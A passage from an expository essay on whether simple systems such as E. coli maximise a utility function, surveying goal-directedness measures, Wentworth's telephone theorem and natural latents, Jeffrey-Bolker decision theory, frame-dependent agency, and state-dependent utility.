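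The same perfect mouse scores 0 on a function that depends only on which side of the grid it ends up on. It goes left half the time and right half the time, so no preference for a side predicts it better than chance. If the function can depend on both what the mouse sees and what it does, the history-matching trick gives every policy without randomness the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by choosing target variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they mention penalising complicated functions as another option.

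The choice of inputs to the decision matters too. Suppose a cell goes towards a grain 80% of the time, and half the grains are sugar while the other half are the indigestible substance from the earlier examples. If we treat the receptors as the cell's only input, it scores 0.19 on reaching sugar, the same as on receptor binding. Sugar is a less likely reward than binding, but a higher $\beta$ makes up for this. If we also count whether the last mouthful was digestible as an input, and the cell still swims to both kinds of grain, its score for sugar falls to about 0.10. This is because the goal predicts nothing on the half of trials where there is no sugar to reach.

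MEG has some properties we would want from such a measure. It is never negative, it is zero for any function that the system's decisions cannot affect, and it doesn't change if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by a nonzero number. But that number can be −1, so the mutant bacterium that swims away from food counts as just as goal-directed about food as a normal one. MEG measures how unlikely it is that a result came about by accident, whether the utility is high or low. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make the measure negative for systems that do worse than chance.

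They also prove that a system scores at least as high on one set of variables as on a later variable if the earlier set accounts for all of the dependence between the system's decisions and the later variable. This holds provided we consider every utility function over each. So if a cell's swimming affects its number of descendants only through the sugar it takes up, the cell must score at least as high on sugar as on descendants. An observer who looks for the highest score will tend to find goals close to the system's actions, even if natural selection shaped those actions for their distant effects.

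They tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for the true reward fell, since many other policies would now do well. The score stayed high when they searched for the function that maximised it. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function rewarding only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward it had optimised.

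### Utility as a code for the world

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) also connects utility to short descriptions, but of the world the system acts on, whereas Orseau and MacDermott look for a good description of the system.

An efficient code gives short codewords to likely outcomes, and an outcome with probability $p$ gets $-\log_2 p$ bits. Wentworth runs this backwards. He starts with a utility function $u$ and builds a model that treats outcomes with high utility as likely:

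$$P(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the code for this model, an outcome takes $\log_2 Z-\alpha u(x)/\ln 2$ bits. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected length of the codeword for whatever happens.

Suppose a bacterium can end up in one of four patches of water, with utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0. With $\alpha=\ln2$, the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so their codewords have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Each length is 3 minus the utility. If running leads to the four patches with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, its expected utility is 1.3 and its expected codeword length is 1.7 bits. Tumbling makes the patches equally likely, so its expected utility is 0.75 and its expected length is 2.25 bits. Compared with tumbling, running therefore shortens the average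 description of where the cell ends up, in a code that gives shorter codewords to patches with higher utility.

The expected length is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the real probabilities are from those in the model. A maximiser therefore makes its surroundings more predictable, more like the model, or both. If the entropy is fixed, it can only make them more like the model.

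When there are infinitely many outcomes, their probabilities may not add up to a finite number. Wentworth deals with this by comparing the lengths of codewords instead of giving each an absolute length. A reader of his essay raised a more basic worry, that the saving in description length can be tiny. If someone dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of the $2^{100}$ states of a world and likes the rest equally, moving the world into a state they like shortens its description only from 100 bits to 99.58.

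The equivalence holds for every utility function over the chosen outcomes, including trivial ones, so it doesn't separate maximisers from other systems. We would also have to count the bits needed to specify the model to find out whether calling a system a maximiser is informative. In the random example above, specifying the model means listing a quarter of all the states.

### Systems too simple to tell

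Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat as being on a knife edge, because the rule "If the temperature is too low, turn on the heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the target". They contrast it with the network that chose moves in the go program AlphaGo. This network plays well even without searching ahead. A description of how it works would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while its goal is just to win at go. Treating the network as an agent therefore shortens the description far more than it does for the thermostat, even though the network only reacts to the board, as the thermostat only reacts to the temperature.

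*E. coli* seems to be closer to the thermostat. In the hour of swimming above, the rule "run when the concentration is rising, otherwise tumble" would have saved the biologist as many bits as the goal did. Someone who thinks there must be a definite answer will see this as a failure of the test. Dennett's defenders can reply that the answer is a matter of degree, and that a near tie is the right result for something so simple.

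The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that a goal is worth attributing when it unites behaviours that have no mechanism in common. An animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by different senses, and these behaviours may share no physiological feature that sets them apart from the rest of what it does. Chemotaxis alone does not meet this condition well, because one signalling pathway explains it. But *E. coli* also makes the enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce, and it does so through different machinery. The goal of getting food covers both behaviours, so it becomes more useful as we include more of what the cell does.

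### Behaviour nobody has seen

These tests score a system only on the situations it has met. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different situations. A cell that starts in a dead end may look aimless, even if it would have swum straight to the sugar from anywhere else. They also warn that the score will be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

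They therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides for a goal, and a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the system has no goal. This gives up part of the original claim, that a system is a maximiser if and only if treating it as one helps predict it. Under that claim, a cell isn't a maximiser if attributing a goal to it doesn't help predict it in any situation we care about. But if the score is only evidence, whether the cell is a maximiser depends on something further, such as how it would behave if an experimenter intervened.

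### Short functions that say nothing about goals

Another objection is that a utility function can be short and predictive without showing what a system wants. A large language model computes its output by passing numbers, called activations, through many layers. This computation probably minimises a reasonably concise function of the activations and the network's weights, called an energy function. The energy function would have the form of a utility function, but its inputs would be activations, and we might learn very little from it about what the characters that the model plays are trying to do, or about what the model will do over a long conversation.

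One answer is that the energy function may be about as complicated as the weights, in which case it is no shorter than a description of the network as a device. But an approximate energy function could be much shorter than the full policy and still take activations as its inputs. A simpler example comes from physics. Orseau and colleagues treat a falling stone as a device because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. Yet a thrown stone follows the path that minimises a quantity called the action. Physicists can write the action in one line, and it predicts the parabola exactly, but few people would conclude that the stone has a goal.

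Millhouse (2021) proposes making Dennett's criterion stricter by considering how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. This counts against reading a chess game into the movements of a random gas, because the program would have to contain most of the game. It doesn't count against the energy function, whose inputs are already quantities in the network and need hardly any interpretation.

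A defender of the predictive view can accept the energy function as a real pattern. If someone could do the calculations and predict a model's outputs better with it than by attributing goals to the model, they would have good reason to use it. But to know whether the model will try to deceive its users, they would still need a function over users and their beliefs, and would have to include those variables among the candidates before running the test.

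## Whether some variables are privileged

An observer testing whether a bacterium maximises something must first choose which variables to try. If the choice is free, an observer who tries receptor binding and another who tries sugar may both be right about the same cell, but if some variables are better candidates whoever is observing, one of them may be mistaken. Wentworth has proposed two ways to find the better candidates. Demski has argued that an agent can have preferences without any basic variables for them to depend on, and a group of reinforcement learning researchers has argued that the choice is always the observer's.

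### Optimisation at a distance

In 2022 Wentworth suggested counting a system as an optimiser only if it steers variables far from itself. One of his reasons was that even a rock trivially optimises its own actions. When people call something an optimiser, they usually mean that it changes something else.

Distance here means the number of layers of variables between two parts of a causal diagram. When someone plans a party, the layers might be the states of the world at each moment between the planning and the party. A reward that a learning program will receive later is also far from the program's actions, which affect it only through a long chain of events.

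This rules out some candidates for the bacterium. The number of seconds it spends running is too close, because it depends only on the bacterium's own actions. Sugar absorbed in the first hour and descendants after a week are both much further away, but the number of receptors occupied an hour from now is as distant as the sugar. Distance alone therefore favours later times over earlier ones, but it doesn't determine which quantity to measure.

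### What survives a long chain of causes

Most of what happens in one place leaves no trace far away, so only some quantities can matter at a distance. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* makes this precise using the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each player has a 10% chance of passing on the opposite. The message is right 90% of the time after one pass, about 55% after ten, and about 50.6% after twenty, which is barely better than chance.

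Information about the original message can never increase as people pass it on, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has levelled off, each pass preserves almost everything that is left. Wentworth shows that a pass preserves everything only if some quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next, which he calls a deterministic constraint. For example, if the players garble the words but never change how many there are, the word count survives to the end of the line, and the rest of the message may disappear.

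The molecules in a sealed box of gas collide chaotically, so their exact positions now are almost useless for predicting their positions much later. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe the gas. In the bacterium's dish, the direction of one run matters little after a few tumbles, but the amount of sugar left in the water still affects where the cells will be an hour later.

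The constraint may hold only on average. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. No single piece preserves the original length, but the errors partly cancel, so the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next. If each cut has a typical error of 1 mm, the average after many generations is off by about 1 mm, the same as a single direct copy.

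Wentworth uses the theorem to redefine actions and observations. Water molecules hit a bacterium's membrane all the time, but few of these collisions affect anything far away. He would count only the cell's effects on distant variables as actions, and only the effects of distant variables on the cell as observations. The exact position of the boundary then matters less, because much the same information crosses it if we move it slightly outwards. A physically small event can still count, since a virus that injects a single molecule of DNA may determine whether the cell exists an hour later.

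*Uncharitable Summary*, a comment on the theorem, describes the mathematics as close to a tautology. In any chain of messages, all we need from the hundredth message to guess the first is the probability it gives to each possible first message. The theorem adds that these probabilities eventually settle down, but it gives no general method for replacing them with a convenient quantity such as temperature. This makes the theorem less useful for finding a utility function's inputs, since the information that survives might be a long list of probabilities that matches no variable we would recognise.

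Another commenter objected that people often lose information and get it back, as when someone mishears a sentence and asks the speaker to repeat it. The theorem can allow for this if each layer includes the speaker's memory as well as the sound, because the information remains in the memory even when it is missing from the sound. Similarly, an observer who follows only the water in the dish could overlook information that the cells store in their DNA.

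### Turning a distant goal into a nearby one

When Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, first suggested that distance might matter, Wentworth had an objection. We can replace any utility function $u$ over distant variables $X$ with one over actions:

$$u'(a)=E[u(X)\mid do(A=a)].$$

Suppose a cell at a fork can turn left, where it has an even chance of absorbing 10 units of sugar or none, or turn right, where it will absorb 6. If its utility is the amount of sugar it absorbs, averaging over the outcomes gives $u'(\text{left})=5$ and $u'(\text{right})=6$. A cell that doesn't care about sugar but values turning left at 5 and turning right at 6 makes the same choice. If the cell observes something before it acts, similar averaging gives a function of its observations and actions, much as Hibbard's formula does.

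Wentworth later replied that every distant goal has an equivalent goal over actions, but a goal over actions may have no distant equivalent. He admitted that he had not shown this. He had answered one objection but still had to prove that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't.

Here is an example of behaviour the condition could exclude. Suppose the fork has a third channel, so turbulent that a cell entering it is equally likely to come out in well A or well B. Of the other two channels, one always leads to A and the other to B. For any utility function over wells, the turbulent channel is worth the average of the other two, so it can never be better than both. If a cell regularly uses extra energy to enter the turbulent channel, and more energy is better for it, then no utility function over wells and remaining energy explains its choice. A utility function over actions can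 explain it by giving the highest value to entering that channel.

But suppose the turbulent channel stained cells blue for life. The cell's colour an hour later would then be a distant variable, and a utility function that assigned higher utility to being blue would fit its behaviour. The observer cannot choose whether the stain lasts, because that is a fact about the dish. This is the best reason to think that distance captures something real. If a system's twitches have no lasting effects, no utility function over distant variables can assign higher utility to twitching.

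The condition works less well for the rock that motivated it. One commenter proposed judging a system by how much it changes its surroundings. A person often tidies a messy room, while a rock in the corner leaves it unchanged. But another recalled a story about a von Neumann lecture, in which he remarked that stable atoms do very well by evolution's standards if success means passing information about yourself into the future. A rock still being a rock in a thousand years is a distant outcome. Wentworth said that his proposal was only a necessary condition, and that a further one would have to require the system to keep reaching its target when its environment changes.

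Other readers asked about systems with nearby goals, such as a bacterium that feeds on molecules already touching it. Wentworth answered that bacteria and people mostly optimise their own future state, which is far away in time. When someone asked about an agent that cares only about variables very close to itself, he said he probably wouldn't care about such an agent, because it would stay in its tiny corner of the universe. That is a sensible reason to study other agents first, but it depends on his interests as an observer and doesn't show that the agent has no utility function.

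### Variables that other models must contain

Another way to look for privileged variables is to ask which ones every good model of an environment would contain. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* connects this approach to the telephone theorem through the example of a gear. We can work out how far the gear has turned from any large chunk of its metal. Once we know the rotation, the small vibrations of one chunk don't help us predict those of a chunk far away. The rotation is therefore the information that distant chunks share.

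Wentworth and Lorell turned this idea into a definition. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable. They call $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

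Their theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model contains a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy.

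Alice needs redundancy because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once we know $X_1$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$. Redundancy is also sufficient, because Bob's latent must determine everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and this includes the value of Alice's latent if each of them determines it.

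Suppose Alice and Bob take two samples of water from opposite sides of a well-stirred dish. The dish is either rich or poor in sugar, and each sample shows which. Each sample also has an odd or even number of water molecules, independently of the other. Alice's latent has two values, rich and poor. Bob's has four, because it also records whether the number of molecules in the first sample was odd or even. Both latents satisfy mediation, but only Alice's satisfies redundancy, since the second sample doesn't show whether the number in the first was odd. Bob can translate both "rich, odd" and "rich, even" into Alice's "rich", but Alice cannot translate in the other direction.

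If Alice's utility function takes richness as its input, Bob's model must therefore contain that input, and nobody has to search for a best match as de Blanc's agent did. If Bob cares whether the number is odd, Alice's model may not contain that variable. When both people use natural latents over the same observations, each can translate into the other's model.

### How close is close enough

Exact natural latents exist only when the two observations always agree about some quantity and are otherwise independent. Interesting examples are usually approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

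In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether most of the flips were heads, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The two majorities usually agree, and knowing the second leaves her with an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. Given the coin's bias, the batches are independent, so their theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within twice this error, or about 0.12 bits. Two bacteria in the same water would give the same result if each had 1,000 receptors that acted independently. The chance that a receptor is occupied would correspond to the coin's bias.

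Whether a variable is a natural latent can depend on how many measurements each observation contains. The receptors of the bacterium described earlier are right about its heading 70% of the time. If separate readings have independent errors, the heading satisfies mediation. But a single reading leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the heading, out of a possible 1, so the heading fails redundancy badly. If the cell kept the same heading for two batches of 25 readings, each batch would leave only about 0.07 bits, and the heading would be close to a natural latent over the two batches. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend grouping 1,000 die rolls into two sets of 500, because the error their theorem allows grows with the number of separate observations.

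Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on what we observe as well as how often. Suppose a grain is equally likely to be sugar or the indigestible substance from the earlier examples. If the observations are the receptor readings of two cells near the grain, neither reveals which it is, so the grain's identity fails redundancy by a full bit. If each observation also records how much energy the cell gained from what it absorbed, each one reveals the grain's identity. An observer could therefore make sugar a natural latent by choosing what to record.

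Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and usually picture two regions separated in space or time. A defender of privileged variables could take the complete physical state of each region as the observation, so that nobody's instruments affect the answer. Sugar would then qualify whenever both regions contained some, because its molecular structure is part of each region's physical state. But this makes almost everything the regions share part of the natural latent, including their temperature and acidity, and the theorem doesn't determine which parts the cell ranks.

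### Things that people value in only one place

Some things that people value are not natural latents. Someone who pays to have a plaque sent out of the solar system wants it to be on the spacecraft. If only the inside of the craft shows whether the plaque is there, no second observation reveals it, and redundancy fails. Her wish still makes sense, and she may be able to explain it to someone whose model includes the plaque. But another model might predict her observations without including it. The ghost believer is worse off, because nothing in the world would reveal whether the ghosts are happy.

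Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect many different minds to use natural latents, though they do not claim that agents value only these. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the things a word could refer to before they heard it. Modern neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise. A natural latent contains the least information needed for mediation, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to store it and little else. This argument suits a bacterium, which has very little memory. Wentworth and Lorell present the use of natural latents as something we should intuitively expect, and have not proved that evolution or training produces it.

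### Preferences without a lowest level

Both of Wentworth's proposals start from a description of the world and look for the variables that matter in it. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) starts from what an agent can think about. Demski criticises what he calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent has a utility function over complete physical states of the universe. The view also holds that a computer could calculate this function to any desired accuracy. On this view, someone who values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

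Demski prefers a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In their theory, both belief and desire apply to propositions, such as "the cell reaches food". Each proposition $p$ has a probability $P(p)$ and a desirability $V(p)$. If we split $p$ into mutually exclusive ways $p_1, p_2,\dots$ in which it could be true, its desirability is their average, weighted by how likely each way is if $p$ is true:

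$$V(p)=\sum_i V(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p).$$

Suppose a cell that reaches food has a three in four chance of having reached sugar, with desirability 8, and a one in four chance of having reached an amino acid, with desirability 4. Reaching food then has desirability 7. We can split "reaches sugar" into reaching it in warm water, with desirability 10, and in cold water, with desirability 6. If these are equally likely, their average is 8, the same desirability we gave sugar before. We could split each of these further by the type of sugar or the positions of its molecules, but we don't have to do so before deciding how desirable reaching food is.

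The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Bolker's theorem requires that we can split every possible proposition further, for example by how a coin would land. The theory therefore has no most detailed descriptions for utility to depend on. Its main condition on preferences is averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" must rank between them, or level with both if they are equally good. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, gives as the standard example an ordering of sets by the expected value of some function. His theorem shows that when preferences satisfy averaging and several other conditions, some pair of probability and desirability functions will reproduce those preferences.

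Jeffrey's theory appeals to Demski partly because it lets an agent have preferences about the distant future that no computer could calculate from a full description of the world. For example, someone might gain 10 points if they ever press a button and lose 10 if they never do. A program that checks the person's future day by day will stop if it finds a press, but otherwise it will search forever. In Jeffrey's theory, the person only needs to assign a probability to eventually pressing the button, and they can lower it each day they put it off.

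A critical review published under Demski's essay doubts that this helps much. Suppose a machine presses the button if a randomly chosen computer program finishes running. Nobody can compute the probability that the machine will press it, so the preferences are no easier to evaluate in Jeffrey's theory than before. The review accepts that defining utility over physical states causes a problem when physics changes, but points out that Demski doesn't say what language the propositions are in or how an agent should update the values it assigns them. It also points to work that addresses the same problem while keeping utility functions. Kosoy's ontological model, described earlier, has a similar aim.

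The missing language matters more for a bacterium than for a person, because we can ask a person which propositions they understand. If an observer says that a cell ranks "there is sugar ahead" above "there is no sugar ahead", the observer has supplied those propositions, and Jeffrey's theory gives no reason to prefer them to propositions about receptor binding. Demski's argument counts against privileging the variables of fundamental physics. It leaves open whether other variables are privileged, and an agent could have Jeffrey's kind of preferences about natural latents.

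### Exchanging belief for value

Jeffrey's theory also gives up some precision about what the agent believes and wants. Take any probability function $P$ and desirability function $V$ that fit an agent's preferences, choose four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and define

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,\bigl(cV(X)+d\bigr),\qquad V'(X)=\frac{aV(X)+b}{cV(X)+d}.$$

The new pair gives the same ranking of propositions as the old pair if three conditions hold. First, $ad-bc$ must be positive, since otherwise the ranking would be reversed or all propositions would tie. Second, $cV(X)+d$ must be positive for every proposition $X$ with non-zero probability, so that the new probabilities are positive. Third, $cV(\Omega)+d$ must equal 1, where $\Omega$ is the proposition that is certainly true, so that its new probability is 1.

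Suppose a bacterium is equally likely to end up in rich water, with desirability 1, or poor water, with desirability −1. The proposition that it ends up in one or the other is certain and has desirability 0. With $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1$, all three conditions hold, and we get the following values.

| Proposition | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rich water | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
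| poor water | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| one or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking is the same, and the new desirabilities still average correctly, since $0.75\times\tfrac23-0.25\times2=0$. But the cell's probability of reaching rich water has changed from 1/2 to 3/4. An observer who knows only how the cell ranks these propositions cannot tell whether it considers rich water more likely and is more averse to poor water than attracted to rich water, or considers the two equally likely and is as averse to one as it is attracted to the other.

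Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* uses a picture, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant, to explain why this happens. We plot each proposition as a point, with its probability $P$ on the horizontal axis and $P\times V$ on the vertical axis. When we join two mutually exclusive propositions with "or", their coordinates add. A proposition's desirability is the slope of the line from the origin to its point, so propositions with steeper lines rank higher. We can rotate or stretch the picture without changing the ranking, as long as we don't reflect it or move any point to the left of the vertical axis. The formula above describes all such changes.

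His example has a traveller who must go left or right and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In one world, left leads to a golden city (worth 1) and right to bandits (−1). In the other, right leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and left to a swamp (−0.5). Going left is better on average, and in the original description she is equally likely to take either route in each world. If we rotate the picture anticlockwise by 30 degrees, going left is still better. But her choice of route is now evidence about which world she is in, even though it can't influence that, and if she goes left she has only about a one in four chance of being in the world with the golden city.

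The two descriptions can even disagree about which outcome is more likely. Suppose the first gives rich water probability 0.4 and desirability 1.5, and poor water probability 0.6 and desirability −1. With the same four numbers as before, the second gives rich water probability 0.7 and poor water 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explains that some disagreement like this must exist when there are infinitely many propositions, because two different probability functions cannot then put them all in the same order.

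The freedom has limits. The new probability of a proposition depends on its old probability and its desirability, so two equally desirable propositions keep the same relative probabilities, and an observer can learn about beliefs by comparing them. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, and prefers $r$, which is incompatible with both. If the agent prefers "$p$ or $r$" to "$q$ or $r$", it must think $p$ less likely than $q$, because $r$ is then more probable given "$p$ or $r$" than given "$q$ or $r$". The freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound, since any $c$ other than zero would then make some probabilities negative.

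There are ways to get a single probability function in other cases too. James Joyce adds conditions on which propositions an agent considers more likely, and Richard Bradley adds conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", to the ones the agent ranks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that either addition is enough. Both require more information than the original ranking provides, and it is hard to see how we could find out a bacterium's attitudes to conditionals.

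The problem also arises outside Jeffrey's theory. *realism and representations in decision theory* points out that when a theorem gives an agent "unique" probabilities, those probabilities are unique only given a rule for combining them with utilities. If we multiply all the probabilities by ten and divide by ten again when we calculate expected utility, we get the same choices. This changes only the scale, but other examples distort the probabilities more and adjust the rule to compensate. So observers who agree on which propositions an agent ranks must also agree on a rule before they can separate its beliefs from its desires.

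### Agency relative to an observer's frame

If observers must supply the propositions and the rule, perhaps there is no fact about a system's goals apart from what they supply. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, the reinforcement learning researchers Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for a general version of this claim. Following earlier work in philosophy and biology, they say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

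The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example about boundaries. When someone feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include, and in some cases one plausible set of variables shows an agent while another shows none. We also need some principle to decide which goals are meaningful, because a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be said to want the room at 20 degrees.

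We might call the bacterium adaptive because it changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings. We might also say that it has followed the same fixed rule throughout and so has not adapted at all. Observers who give these two descriptions agree about everything the cell does and differ only about which changes to count as adaptation.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks we can find agents without making any choices. However, Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, and showing that several are plausible isn't enough to establish that. Velocity depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined reference frames mathematically nor proved their claim, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame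 are defensible. They mention predictive power as one possibility, and distance and natural latents could be others.

Some conclusions may also hold in every reasonable frame. If we move the bacterium's boundary from its membrane to just beyond the tips of its flagella, we change the list of its actions, but it still ends up near the sugar, and the same distant quantities still predict where it will be. But whether the cell pursues sugar or receptor binding depends on which observations we include, as the indigestible grain example showed. So frame-dependence is a matter of degree, and we have to check it for each claim.

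### What would settle the dispute

The case for privileged variables would be much stronger with a theorem showing that any system that does well across a wide enough range of environments must keep track of the same variables, up to translation. Wentworth and Lorell have shown that if two models contain natural latents over the same observations, the latents can be translated between the models, but not that successful systems must contain natural latents. The stronger theorem would also need a way to choose the observations that doesn't depend on the variables we hope to find.

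Biologists could look for evidence by putting two organisms with different receptors and ways of moving in the same dish, fitting a model to each separately, and checking whether the variables in one model are functions of those in the other. If this worked across many unrelated organisms, it would suggest that the environment limits which variables work. If organisms that did equally well kept requiring variables that no one could translate into each other, the observer's choice would look more important. Different people would have to fit the models without agreeing on the variables beforehand, since otherwise a match might only reflect their agreement.

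Even if we could identify every privileged variable, there would still be several candidates for the domain of the utility function. Every good model of a cell in a dish might include temperature, acidity and sugar concentration, but the cell might rank outcomes by only one of them. To find out which, an observer would need to see what the cell gives up to change each variable, and to know that giving it up was a loss to the cell.

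## Whether a measuring stick can be found without assuming an agent

When a cell uses energy to reach one well instead of another, an observer can use that energy to measure how much the cell values the well only if having less energy leaves the cell worse off. In 2022 Wentworth posed this difficulty as a challenge. Suppose we have a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics. We can see the state of everything in it and the rules by which the state changes, but nothing is labelled as money, fuel or food. What program could we run on the simulation to list its resources?

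The program has to identify resources without first finding agents and checking what they use, because the resources are meant to help us find the agents. Wentworth argued that if we had a list of resources derived from physics alone, coherence theorems would give us a nontrivial sense in which some physical systems contain agents and others don't. He presumed that the list would also let us put a limit on how far a system can steer the world.

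One reader suggested using an agent as the detector. The agent would be a program that reasons about its own choice in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. We would give it a description of the simulated world. If assuming that it cooperates lets the program prove something about that world that it couldn't prove otherwise, the world presumably contains agents that reason as it does. Another commenter objected that low-level physics has no place for a notion like cooperation, and the reader answered that the notion belongs to the detector rather than the world. But this detector would find only agents that resemble it, so it would miss a bacterium, and it wouldn't tell us what the agents it found use as resources.

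### How decision theory gets its stick

Decision theorists have known how to measure utility for about a century. Each of their main methods assumes a measuring stick at the outset.

Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, uses a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, which he calls ethically neutral. Whether a certain coin lands heads might be one. Suppose someone prefers a concert to a dinner, but doesn't mind whether she gets the concert on heads and the dinner on tails or the other way round. She must think heads and tails equally likely, or she would want the concert on the likelier side. We can now use the coin to compare gaps in utility. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then

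$$\tfrac12u(A)+\tfrac12u(D)=\tfrac12u(B)+\tfrac12u(C),$$

so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. The method presupposes that she understands conditional offers and that the coin really is neutral for her.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured utility using lotteries with known odds. We give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. If someone is indifferent between a weekend away and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the weekend has utility 0.7 for her. The measuring stick is the chance of getting the best outcome, and it works well because chances add and a higher chance is better. But we can say a higher chance is better only because we already know that she wants that outcome, and she must also believe the stated odds.

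Leonard Savage's method does not need known odds. Lara Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* retells his example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into an omelette. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, so breaking the egg gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state. We can learn how the cook ranks outcomes from his preferences among constant acts. We can learn whether he thinks the egg is more likely to be good or rotten by asking in which case he would rather win a prize.

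The prize has to be equally welcome in both states, or the second comparison would mix up the agent's beliefs with its desires. Savage takes outcomes to include everything the agent cares about, which ought to guarantee this, but it also makes many constant acts impossible. If a cell's stored energy matters more when food is scarce, the full outcome is "one unit left while food is scarce", and no act can produce that when food is plentiful. If we leave out the scarcity, the outcome can occur in both states but is no longer worth the same in both.

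Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) combined the two approaches by adding a roulette wheel with known odds to a horse race with unknown ones. The wheel is used to measure utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a prize if a certain horse wins and having a 30% chance of the same prize on the wheel. Then she gives the horse a 0.3 probability of winning. This again assumes the prize is worth the same to her whichever horse wins.

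### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) what can go wrong when that assumption fails. In their example, an agent can be paid in dollars or yen, and the exchange rate depends on the state of the world. In a version with two states, a dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2. The agent thinks the states are equally likely, and her utility is the number of dollars she has, whichever state occurs.

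An observer who uses yen as the measuring stick, assuming a yen is worth the same in both states, will infer different probabilities. The agent is indifferent between getting 100 yen if state 1 occurs and 200 yen if state 2 occurs, since each gives her a half chance of a dollar's worth of yen. The observer concludes that she thinks state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

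| Offer | In dollars, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | In yen, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen in state 1 | 0.50 | 66.7 |
| 200 yen in state 2 | 0.50 | 66.7 |
| 150 yen in state 1 | 0.75 | 100 |
| 250 yen in state 2 | 0.625 | 83.3 |

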